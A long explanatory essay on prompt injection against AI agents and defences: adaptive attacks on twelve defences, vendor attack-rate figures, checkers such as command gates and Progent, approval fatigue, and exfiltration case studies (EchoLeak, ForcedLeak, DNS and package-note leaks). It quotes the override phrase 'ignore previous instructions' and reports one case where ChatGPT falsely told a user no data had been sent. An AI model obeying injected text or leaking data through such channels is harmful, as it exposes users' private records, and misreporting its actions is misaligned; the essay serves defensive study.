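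Villa and colleagues prove a result about combining two systems, a "creative" AIOracle that proposes results and a "boring" one that accepts or rejects them. If each is complete and secure for its own part of φ, the combination is complete and secure for all of φ. If the boring half of an email assistant is another language model, the problem remains, because the theorem requires a guarantee about the second model that nobody has for the first. Villa and colleagues expect the two halves to be similarly complex. They also discuss an earlier proof that output filters can fail completely against a malicious model, because the model can hide a message in harmless-looking results and the filter can't decode it. This is the kind of covert channel that worried Lampson, but Villa and colleagues object that such a model would not count as complete.

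### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Many researchers have tried to make models resist injection by prompting, training or filtering, and have reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 such defences against injection and jailbreaking, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

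Their attacks all work in a loop that tries a text, measures how close it came to the goal, and uses the result to write a better one. One version is a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the mutations. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write the attacks, rewarding it for texts that come closer to success. The group also held an online competition with more than 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had never worked.

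Two of the defences only alter the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Both looked strong against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, with attack success rates as low as 1%. The genetic algorithm raised the success rate above 95% against each. The human competitors found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Both designs assume that the attacker succeeds by distracting the model from the user's task. One successful attack on sandwiching presented the attacker's request as a step that the user's task required, so repeating the task did not help.

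Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks, which is meant to teach it to resist new ones, but they were no more robust to adaptive attacks. Filters have a similar weakness. David C warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can reword. A learned filter is more flexible but still has to judge text that the attacker wrote.

These experiments show that the original evaluations were misleading, but they do not measure how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed themselves a lot of computing power, and they warn against ranking the defences by score because each was tested differently.

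### Attack rates for newer models

Developers have since reported much lower rates. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The figures below are for both models with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. A scenario counts as broken if any of the attacker's attempts on it succeeds. The last column shows results with Anthropic's safeguards added. For coding and computer use, these are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. For the browser, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

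| Setting | Tries per scenario | Opus 4.8: attempts that succeed | Opus 4.8: scenarios broken | Opus 5: attempts that succeed | Opus 5: scenarios broken | Opus 5 with safeguards: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

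The improvement is large in every row. After the browser result, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article also recalled OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. If the scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attacker breaking about 2.3% of all such scenarios.

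Safeguards account for part of the progress, and some work much better than others. When Anthropic tested an earlier model, Opus 4.5, in the browser, the company's old safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while a new set reduced it to 1.4%.

A measured attack success rate of zero also depends on the attacker. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the computer-use attacker never succeeded against the model with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts, and the company said it would develop stronger attacks. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in that setting. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The published rates alone don't show whether the test had become harder or the model weaker. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, so a good result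 in one setting is weak evidence of security in another.

The Opus 5 figures need similar care. Anthropic tuned the coding attacker against earlier models and then reused it on Opus 5, so it is less adaptive than the attackers Nasr and colleagues used. A live contest in which people attack Opus 5 directly was still in preparation. Comparable evidence from other companies is scarce. VentureBeat compared safety documents published up to May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one type of tool, and that Google's documents contained no injection benchmark.

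### What happens when the attacker tries again?

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 are a good test of the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which assumes that the attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Anthropic's own card charts results for the same numbers of attempts, with one chart for indirect injection alone and another that adds direct injection and jailbreaking. According to the card, the attacks came from expert human testers, and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several models. These attacks are therefore harder than average.

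If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.953<sup>10</sup>, or about 38%, for ten attempts and 1 − 0.953<sup>100</sup>, or about 99%, for a hundred. The reported 63% is far lower than 99%.

A simple model accounts for the gap. Suppose that these attacks never succeed in 37% of the scenarios, and that each attempt succeeds with probability 7.46% in the other 63%. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt (0.63 × 7.46%), 34% for ten (0.63 × (1 − 0.9254<sup>10</sup>)), and 63% for a hundred, which almost matches the reported numbers. Other mixtures would fit too, but any such mixture makes the average misleading for an individual company. The company doesn't know which group its assistant belongs to, and if it is in the vulnerable group, a persistent attacker is nearly certain to get in.

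In Opus 5's computer-use result, for example, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successes occurred in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about once in every 13 attempts.

Anthropic has retired the older benchmark because its models were scoring near the maximum, and now uses another from Gray Swan with 28 scenarios and 1,130 selected attacks. This table sets the reported figures beside the formula:

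| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The 4.7% and 0.2% in the first column come from different benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly. On the newer benchmark, the fair comparison between Anthropic's models is 5.5% for Opus 4.8 against 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic also notes that it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while other companies' public services may have included some.

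### Are low rates enough?

Enthusiasm for these results is understandable. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who was more excited about Opus 5's resistance to injection than about any of its other scores. Organisations accept small failure rates elsewhere, and an assistant that sorts newsletters doesn't need the strongest security guarantees. If successful attacks are rare and do little harm, the time the assistant saves may easily outweigh that harm.

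Anthropic adds that its tests favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system and each further attempt increases the risk of detection. If the defender notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out, and attempts are otherwise independent, an attacker who keeps trying has a total chance of success of *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *d* at 10%, this is about 2% when *p* is 0.2% and 33% when *p* is 4.7%. Without detection, it would climb towards 100% in both cases. David C recommends logging tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed calls may reveal it.

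This is a good argument for many uses, but it assumes that *p* is stable. Attackers can raise *p*, whereas a hard disk doesn't fail more often because someone wants the data on it. With spotlighting, *p* rose from about 1% to above 95% when the attacker changed method and the defence stayed the same. An attacker who can buy access to the same model can also refine much of the attack in private, without leaving a trace in the company's logs.

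The size of the loss also matters. Bhattarai and Vu argue that a 5% attack success rate is not reassuring when one success can expose credentials. A single company can account for this by calculating its expected cost, if it can put a price on losing the account file. This works less well for the developer of a popular agent. Anthropic points out that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without targeting anyone. If 100,000 agents read the page and the attack works 0.2% of the time, about 200 of them are compromised.

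### The comparison with human staff

Companies already let employees read private files and send email without a proof of how they will behave. One view is that demanding a proof about the model therefore holds software to a standard that no employee meets, and that the sensible question is whether the agent leaks data less often than an employee does.

The comparison with human clerks is fair for honest mistakes, where a low enough error rate could make the agent the better choice, but it is weaker for attacks. Clerks differ in experience and temperament, so a message that deceives one will fail with many others. Copies of a model have the same weights, and if they run in the same product with similar instructions, an attack that works on one is likely to work on most of them. Agents could therefore fail less often than people on average but have far more failures on their worst day.

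Software has some advantages over human staff. A developer can correct every copy at once, and a company can record every tool call and withdraw a permission between steps, which it can hardly do with a clerk who has already read the file. Companies also don't rely only on their staff's good judgement. The company that employs Ana requires Cara to approve the payments Ana enters, rather than trying to prove beforehand that Ana is honest.

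## What does checking every tool call guarantee?

A checker between the model and its tools can guarantee that no forbidden call executes, whatever the model has read. Whether the permitted calls are harmless depends on the rules people write for the checker.

### The command gate

Bhattarai and Vu call their checker a command gate. The developer first lists every type of action the agent may propose, with the parameters each one takes. For the email assistant the list might be ReadInbox(date), ReadAccounts(customer), SendEmail(recipient, subject, body) and FetchPage(address). A function σ takes an action, its parameters and some context, such as the user's identity and the current session, and returns "allow" or "deny". Each tool call then goes through three phases:

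1. The model proposes an action from the list, in a fixed format.
2. Ordinary code, with no language model in it, computes σ.
3. If σ returns "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real request to the mail server or the database. The model never writes that request itself.

The adapter matters because the checker and the mail server might parse the same text differently. If the checker checks only the first address in the recipient field but the mail server delivers to every address there, an attacker could get a message out by adding a second address. The developer can prevent this by having the adapter build the request from exactly the parameters the checker approved.

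Bhattarai and Vu's theorem assumes that σ is deterministic, contains no language model, and decides on every action before the action is executed. Under these conditions, no sequence of model outputs can cause the adapter to execute an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies. This follows almost directly, because the adapter executes an action only if σ returns "allow".

The theorem assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if an attacker controls every token the model produces. The gate therefore meets the definition of "secured by design" for any outcome that σ excludes. But the theorem also holds whether or not σ is sensible. The attacker still gets the account file if σ allows email to any address, and the assistant is useless if σ denies everything.

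Bhattarai and Vu accept that writing good rules is hard. They relate the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, to the general question of whether an action is safe, and they claim only to enforce rules that people specify. Their targets, which are not measurements, are for a gate to block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and reduce task success by less than 10%.

A finite list of actions also restricts very little if one of them is very general. An action called RunCommand(text) would let the model pass a whole program as the parameter, and σ would then have to check programs. Bhattarai and Vu exclude free-form execution for this reason. Their approach suits an email assistant better than a programming agent, which does much of its work by running commands.

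### Least privilege for an agent

Under least privilege, the assistant should have only the permissions it needs to answer the supplier. The company can limit them in several ways:

- It can remove tools. Answering the supplier doesn't require web pages, so the company can leave FetchPage off the list for this task.
- It can narrow the arguments of the tools that remain, so that SendEmail accepts only the supplier's address.
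- It can give the assistant a read-only login to the accounts database. The database will then refuse any change, even if the checker has a bug. This protects the records from alteration but not from theft, since a thief only needs to read them.
- It can scope permissions to the task, so that they expire when the assistant has sent its reply.
- It can make the assistant act with the user's rights, so that the database treats a request made for Ana as Ana's own.

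Removing whole tools is the crudest of these measures. One defence in the AgentDojo benchmark uses a language model to select the tools a request needs, then removes the others before the agent starts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared this filter with rules that also cover tool arguments. The filter let more attacks succeed and reduced utility more, because it can only allow or remove a whole tool. The assistant needs SendEmail to answer the supplier, but with unrestricted access to that tool it can write to anyone.

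Each request also needs its own rules, which a person or a system has to write. Rules written for the supplier's invoice would block Ana from booking a meeting, and rules loose enough to allow everything she might ask for would stop few attacks.

### The confused deputy

Many companies would find it simpler to give the assistant its own role, with every permission any employee might need it to use. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains what goes wrong with this arrangement, using a "nearly true" story about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare.

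Users could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

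The user had no right to access the billing file, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user who ran it and the operators who had allowed it to write in its directory. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file.

Suppose the company creates an Agent role that combines the permissions of Clerk and Approver, so that the assistant can help everyone. Cara, who isn't allowed to read the account file, asks the assistant to summarise it. CheckAccess checks the Agent role's permissions and returns "true", so Cara gets the contents. Ana could likewise ask the assistant to approve a payment she has just entered. The company's proof that neither Ana nor Cara holds both roles is still valid, but it no longer ensures that one person enters a payment and another approves it.

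If the assistant acts with the rights of whoever is asking, both of these requests fail. But an instruction injected through the supplier's email then runs with Ana's rights, so the stranger uses her authority just as the Tymshare user used the compiler's.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify an object and authorise its use. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no such capability to supply, and knowing the file's name would not give access to it.

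Ana's request could give the assistant capabilities to access one supplier's record and reply to one address. If an injected instruction mentioned the payroll or a journalist's address, the assistant would have no capability for either, but it could still misuse the capabilities it had.

### Progent's rules

Shi and colleagues built Progent, which applies least privilege to each tool call. A policy is a list of rules, and each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. The conditions can require an exact value, set a numerical limit or match a text pattern. For example, a rule might allow the tool that sends Slack messages only when the recipient is Alice.

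When the model proposes a call, the checker selects the rules for that tool and tests the forbidding rules first. If none applies, it tests the allowing rules. It blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then gets an error message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue with the user's task.

Writing such rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request and the available tools, before any untrusted content is read. That information often isn't enough for a complete policy. In Shi and colleagues' example, Alice asks her agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list tells it to summarise her recent messages and post the summary to her own Slack account, but these steps aren't known until the agent reads the email. The policy then has to change in response to text that an attacker might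 have written.

Progent handles changes as follows:

1. A language model decides whether the latest tool call could justify a change. It sees the call but not the result, so text in the result can't influence this decision.
2. If a change may be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the solver tests whether *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*) for the new policy *P*′.
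4. If the test succeeds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. If the test fails, the change counts as an expansion and needs explicit approval.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model that writes the policy. In their tests only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review.

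Monotonic confinement limits changes to the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy was right to begin with. In the example, the expansion after the to-do email lets the agent post on Slack, and only a later update narrows this permission to messages addressed to Alice. Before that update, a forged tool result could lead the model to narrow the permission to the attacker's account instead. The solver would accept this change because it grants no new permissions.

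As with the command gate, the guarantee holds only if every call passes through the checker. Users can run Progent as a proxy between an existing agent and its external tools without changing the agent. But Shi and colleagues warn that tools built into the agent bypass the proxy. To cover those tools, a developer has to add Progent to the agent's own code.

### Progent's results on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o acting as the agent and writing the policies, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on utility. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement provides no guarantee in that setting, because an attacker who manipulates the policy-writing model into expanding a permission gets it. The 1.0% therefore measures how well GPT-4o chose the permissions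 that deterministic code then enforced.

Most of the protection came from the policy that GPT-4o wrote before reading anything untrusted. When Shi and colleagues kept that policy fixed for the whole task, the attack success rate was 2.5%. Rejecting all expansions of the policy gave the lowest rate of the fully automatic settings. With manual approval the rate was 0%, but this assumes a reviewer who never allows unrestricted money transfers and always rejects expansions that add a malicious address.

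Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because an agent can book the wrong hotel using only permitted calls. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successes involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed, so a person might also have confused them.

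Villa and colleagues object that the guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to relax them. The solver addresses the second objection only if whoever approves policy expansions can recognise a bad one.

### An independent adaptive test

Given the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, a low attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks is weak evidence of security by itself. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent's policy-writing model and found that they raised the success rate only marginally. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, as both the agent and the policy writer.

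In the adaptive attack, the attacker describes their goal as a harmless step the user has already authorised, hoping that the policy-writing model will add the necessary permission. The tests used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings. Each task was paired with every attack in its setting, and everything was run three times. The utility figures are for the standard attack.

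| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and adaptive attack | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its harmless wording made the agent itself less likely to follow the instruction, so the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The workspace results add no information about Progent, because the small model ignored the injections there even without a defence. For banking and Slack alone, the average attack success rate is about 39% without a defence, 6% with Progent, and 4% with Progent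 under the adaptive attack.

Progent had much larger drawbacks here than in the original tests. Utility fell by two-fifths, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. One possible reason is that a small model writes poor policies, which block tool calls that the task needs.

The test used only one attack template and a small sample. Narisetty and colleagues did not use the model's weights to optimise the attack, and they did not try to reach the attacker's goal through permitted calls alone, which they name as the next experiment. Their results have not been peer reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. The test offers some evidence that a deterministic checker is harder to defeat than a learned filter, but a determined attacker might do much better than the attack tested here.

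### Approving a tool and approving a call

A checker can also pass the decision to a person. The effect of that person's approval depends on whether it covers a tool or one exact call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the two, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle.

Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checker but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can use injection to tell two possible secrets apart, some input would also let them tell those secrets apart through the reference agent. This definition allows disclosures that are part of the task, such as sharing the user's free times with people who request a meeting.

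In both of Dongol's examples, an agent repeatedly reads an email, gets a reply that Alice has approved, and sends it. The agent also has private data in memory that it is never supposed to send. An attacker emails the agent an instruction to send that data.

In the first example, Alice approves each use of the email tool, and each approval permits one message with any content. If the model obeys the attacker after Alice approves her reply but before the agent sends it, her approval instead authorises the attacker's message, which carries the stolen data and which she never sees. The checker then blocks her reply because the approval has been used.

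In the second example, Alice approves the exact arguments of the call, so the checker now allows an injected message only if it is identical to her reply. Dongol proves that an attacker who sees the content and order of the messages learns nothing extra if the injected instructions ask only for messages and the model eventually stops obeying them.

One leak remains if the attacker can also time the messages. When the private data matches the approved reply exactly, the injected message goes out in place of that reply, one step early. This would hardly ever happen with a long letter. But if the secret and the reply are each a "yes" or "no", an attacker who sees the reply and its timing can work out the secret.

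Dongol's proofs cover agents whose plan is fixed before they read untrusted content, and they assume that the approved reply is trustworthy. But an email assistant usually drafts the reply after reading the supplier's message. If the draft contains private data and Alice approves it without noticing, the checker will send it.

### How carefully do people review requests?

Most of the evidence comes from programming agents, because they ask for permission often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

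The blog Hyrax reports a more informative test by Anthropic, which used commands known to be dangerous. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions. These figures are second-hand, and people reviewing emails might do better than people reviewing computer commands.

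In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which replaces most manual review, the default on several of its plans. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. If the reported figures are right, the change is sensible for most users, but it doesn't guarantee security. Auto mode's classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and attackers can adapt to a learned filter.

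These results count against relying on Dongol's more secure design as the main defence. Approving exact calls requires reading every message carefully, and people seem to read less carefully the more often they are asked to approve something. A company could reserve human review for rare and serious requests, such as Progent's expansions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans more carefully than single commands. The comparison is weak, though, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different approach.

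### Permitted calls that add up to a leak

Suppose the company does most of this well. The assistant acts with Ana's rights, has no web tool, and can send email only to the supplier's address. It may read the account file, because the invoice is in there. The supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox, adds a line to the email asking for the full file "for reconciliation". The assistant then proposes three calls:

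1. It asks to read this morning's messages. The checker allows this, since Ana asked for an answer to one of them.
2. It asks to read the account file, which the checker allows because the task requires it.
3. It asks to send an email to the supplier's address, with the whole account file in the body. The checker allows this too, because the recipient is correct and no rule restricts the body.

The checker has worked correctly, and the command-gate theorem still holds. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent examines a call's arguments but doesn't track where the data in them came from, so it has the same limitation as CheckAccess.

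Checking tools separately can miss a danger that arises only when they are combined. Dongol describes an agent that looks up a private account number and then summarises an email. The agent is secure if it can do only one of two things, read the inbox or fetch web pages. If it can do both, it leaks, because an injected instruction can make it fetch an address that contains the account number.

A rule against sending email after reading the account file would prevent the leak but also block the reply. The company could instead restrict the assistant to the supplier's own record, which would protect the other customers. That record might still contain internal notes, such as the highest price the company is willing to pay.

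A rule that searches the body for account numbers would catch a direct copy, but the model could write the digits as words or encode them another way. Even a strict list of permitted values can leak a little information. Dongol describes a checker that lets the agent fetch only one particular newsletter. An injected instruction tells the agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. An attacker who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns whether the secret is 0.

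The company could go further and replace the free text with a template: "We will pay invoice [number] on [date]." With 20 open invoices and 30 possible dates, the assistant can send only 600 different messages. The content of each message can then carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 600, or about 9.2, bits, so an attacker would need about 870 messages to extract a 1,000-byte file. But the assistant could no longer tell the supplier why the payment is late.

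## Can the outbound channels be closed?

A reply template limits what the email assistant can leak by email, but it achieves little if the assistant can also put the account file into a web address. The company therefore has to consider every outbound channel, including those that people don't usually think of as sending data.

Willison thinks outbound communication is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. Closing a known channel is often simple, but a guarantee requires finding every channel.

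### Channels besides email

A read-only web tool can still leak data through the addresses it requests. The blog post *The Read-Only Lie* makes this point about Claude's web_fetch tool, which can request pages but can't submit anything to them.

A search query normally goes to a search company, not an attacker. But when Notion, a note-taking service, introduced agents in September 2025, their search tool also accepted web addresses. Willison describes Abi Raghuram's demonstration that instructions hidden in a PDF could make the agent put a client list into an address on the attacker's server and "search" for it, which sent the list to the attacker.

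The assistant's answer to its user is another channel if the chat program displays links and images. A link leaks data when the user clicks it, while an image leaks data as soon as it loads, because the browser automatically contacts the image's server. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reports that those emails could include images from outside servers, so data could leave when the user opened an email.

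Agents that run code have less visible channels. They may download software packages, and those requests carry information. Before a program connects to a named server, it looks up the server's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup can be forwarded to a name server that the domain's owner runs. The owner then receives any text contained in the name, even if a firewall blocks the connection.

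An agent can also leak data by writing it somewhere an attacker can read. The company General Analysis described a programming agent with full access to a Supabase database. The agent reads a support ticket from an attacker, copies private records into the same ticket, and the attacker reads them there. Read-only access to the database prevents this. In August 2025, Salesforce took the milder measure of requiring a person to confirm some of its own agents' actions, such as adding a comment to a customer's case, according to its *Security Advisories*. The company warned customers to expect more confirmation requests, which may lead to approval fatigue.

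Every channel has a complete remedy, but each remedy removes something useful:

| Channel | Where the data travels | What would close it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web requests | In the address or a submitted form | No web access | Looking things up online |
| Search queries | In the query | Searching only a local collection | Current information from the web |
| Links in the answer | In the address, after a click | Plain text with no links | Clickable sources |
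| Images in the answer | In the address, on display | No images from other servers | Charts and photographs hosted elsewhere |
| Package downloads | In the request, or in notes stored with a package | A fixed set of packages installed beforehand | Software nobody knew the task would need |
| Name lookups | In the name | No lookups from inside the sandbox | Programs that find servers by name |
| Writes to shared storage | In the record | Read-only access | Updating records and answering tickets |

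A company could close all of these channels by running the agent and the model on a machine with no network connection and showing the answers to an employee as plain text. The agent could still summarise contracts or check invoice totals, but it couldn't answer the supplier. Most products instead keep some channels open and restrict where data can go.

### Restrictions on the destination

The simplest restriction is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. The software refuses requests to any other destination. The entries are usually domains, such as that of the supplier's website. This check gives the same kind of guarantee as the command gate.

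A content security policy is an allowlist enforced by the user's browser. The server that supplies a web page also sends a list of domains from which the page may load images and other material, and the browser blocks material from any other domain. This prevents the page from automatically sending data to unlisted domains through image requests, but restricting images doesn't prevent data from leaving through a link the user clicks.

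Some companies therefore also remove links from the agent's answers. According to the security company PromptArmor, Salesforce's web app replaces any address outside a trusted list with a placeholder. Glean, a workplace search company, lets administrators choose between removing only the more suspicious addresses and logging them all without changing the answer. Logging helps a company investigate a leak but doesn't prevent one.

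Checking the arguments of each tool call isn't enough for agents that run code, because a program can open its own connections. A developer can run the code in a sandbox with no direct network access and route its traffic through a proxy, a separate program that checks each destination against a list of permitted ones. The proxy can also do the name lookups, checking the list before each one. This covers any program the agent writes, if traffic can't bypass the proxy.

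Most web traffic is encrypted, so a basic proxy can read a request's domain but not the page or account it concerns. Anthropic's Claude Cowork limited outbound web traffic to a list of domains that included Anthropic's own API. In January 2026, Willison recounts, PromptArmor showed that an injected instruction could make the agent upload the user's files through that API with the attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same weakness in Claude's code-running tool. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could block requests that don't use the user's own key, but the company would then have to trust the proxy with everything the agent sends.

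Software can also restrict addresses by where they came from. Anthropic's web_fetch tool refuses addresses that the model composed. The developer version that Willison (2025) describes accepts only addresses already in the conversation, for instance in a user's message or a search result. If an injected instruction tells Claude to attach private data to an address and visit it, the tool refuses because the resulting address hasn't appeared in the conversation. This rule blocks the most common form of the attack without anyone having to decide which websites are trustworthy.

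Willison still saw a weakness, because developers often insert untrusted content into the text that the software treats as the user's message, and any address in that content then qualifies. Anthropic's documentation acknowledged a residual risk and also offered an ordinary domain allowlist. Willison thought the allowlist was much stronger, as long as none of the listed domains could pass data to an attacker, which he called "a tricky proposition".

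### EchoLeak and the trusted domain that forwarded requests

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that a stranger could extract this data by sending one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. Copilot retrieved the email when the employee asked a question on a related topic.

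Microsoft had several defences. A classifier was supposed to catch injected instructions but missed an email whose instructions seemed meant for a human reader. Other software removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers but didn't recognise every way of writing them. The content security policy still prevented the browser from loading an image from the attacker's server.

The policy allowed images from a long list of domains, most of them Microsoft's own. One address belonging to Microsoft Teams would fetch another address on a visitor's behalf. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes it as a proxy that the policy allowed. The browser contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft's server passed the data to the attacker.

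The browser enforced the policy correctly, but the policy relied on the false assumption that data sent to a trusted domain stays with the domain's owner. The policy that Ravia reproduces has about 30 distinct entries, several of which cover every subdomain of a large service. To justify the assumption, Microsoft would have had to check everything those services could do with an incoming request, and check again whenever one of them changed. Ravia reports that Microsoft found no affected customers.

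The email program Superhuman had a similar problem. It allowed images from the Google domain that hosts documents. Willison explains that Google Forms is on the same domain and saves data included in the web address of a request. An attacker can therefore collect data with their own form, and a list of allowed domains can't block that form without blocking the rest of the domain.

### The expired domain in Salesforce's agent

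Salesforce's Agentforce lets employees ask an agent about customer records, some of which come from web forms that anyone can fill in. In *ForcedLeak* (2025), the security research group Noma Labs describes putting instructions into such a form. The instructions stayed in the resulting record until an employee asked the agent about it.

Salesforce's content security policy blocked images from domains that weren't on its allowlist, but the list included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers bought that domain for $5. When the agent's answer included an image from it, the browser sent customers' email addresses to the researchers' server.

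The allowlist entry became unsafe when the trusted domain changed owners, although neither the policy nor the browser had changed. An allowlist therefore needs continuing checks, even when the software has been proven to enforce it. The published policy also allowed every address under amazonaws.com, where many unrelated Amazon customers host their own material. Noma didn't report a leak through that entry, but you can't tell much about who receives the data from knowing that Amazon owns the domain.

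Noma reported the problem in July 2025 and published it in September, after Salesforce had recovered the domain. Salesforce also made its list of trusted addresses mandatory for agents. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or face disrupted service. This gives administrators a reason to make the list long, but every extra entry gives an attacker another service to probe for weaknesses.

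### The isolated containers that shared a service

ChatGPT can write and run programs in a container, a restricted environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) confirmed that ordinary connections failed but found that domain name lookups still worked. The researchers used these lookups to send out data from a conversation and to return commands to the container.

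In one demonstration, a customised version of ChatGPT acted as a doctor. It read a user's laboratory results and sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server. The user saw no request for approval, although ChatGPT normally shows one before sending data to an outside service. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't. OpenAI completed its fix in February 2026.

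Check Point published a second finding in September. When ChatGPT's containers needed new software packages, they got them from an internal package service so that they wouldn't need the internet. OpenAI had also blocked different accounts' containers from contacting each other. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers could still attach notes to items in the package service, and other accounts' containers could read those notes.

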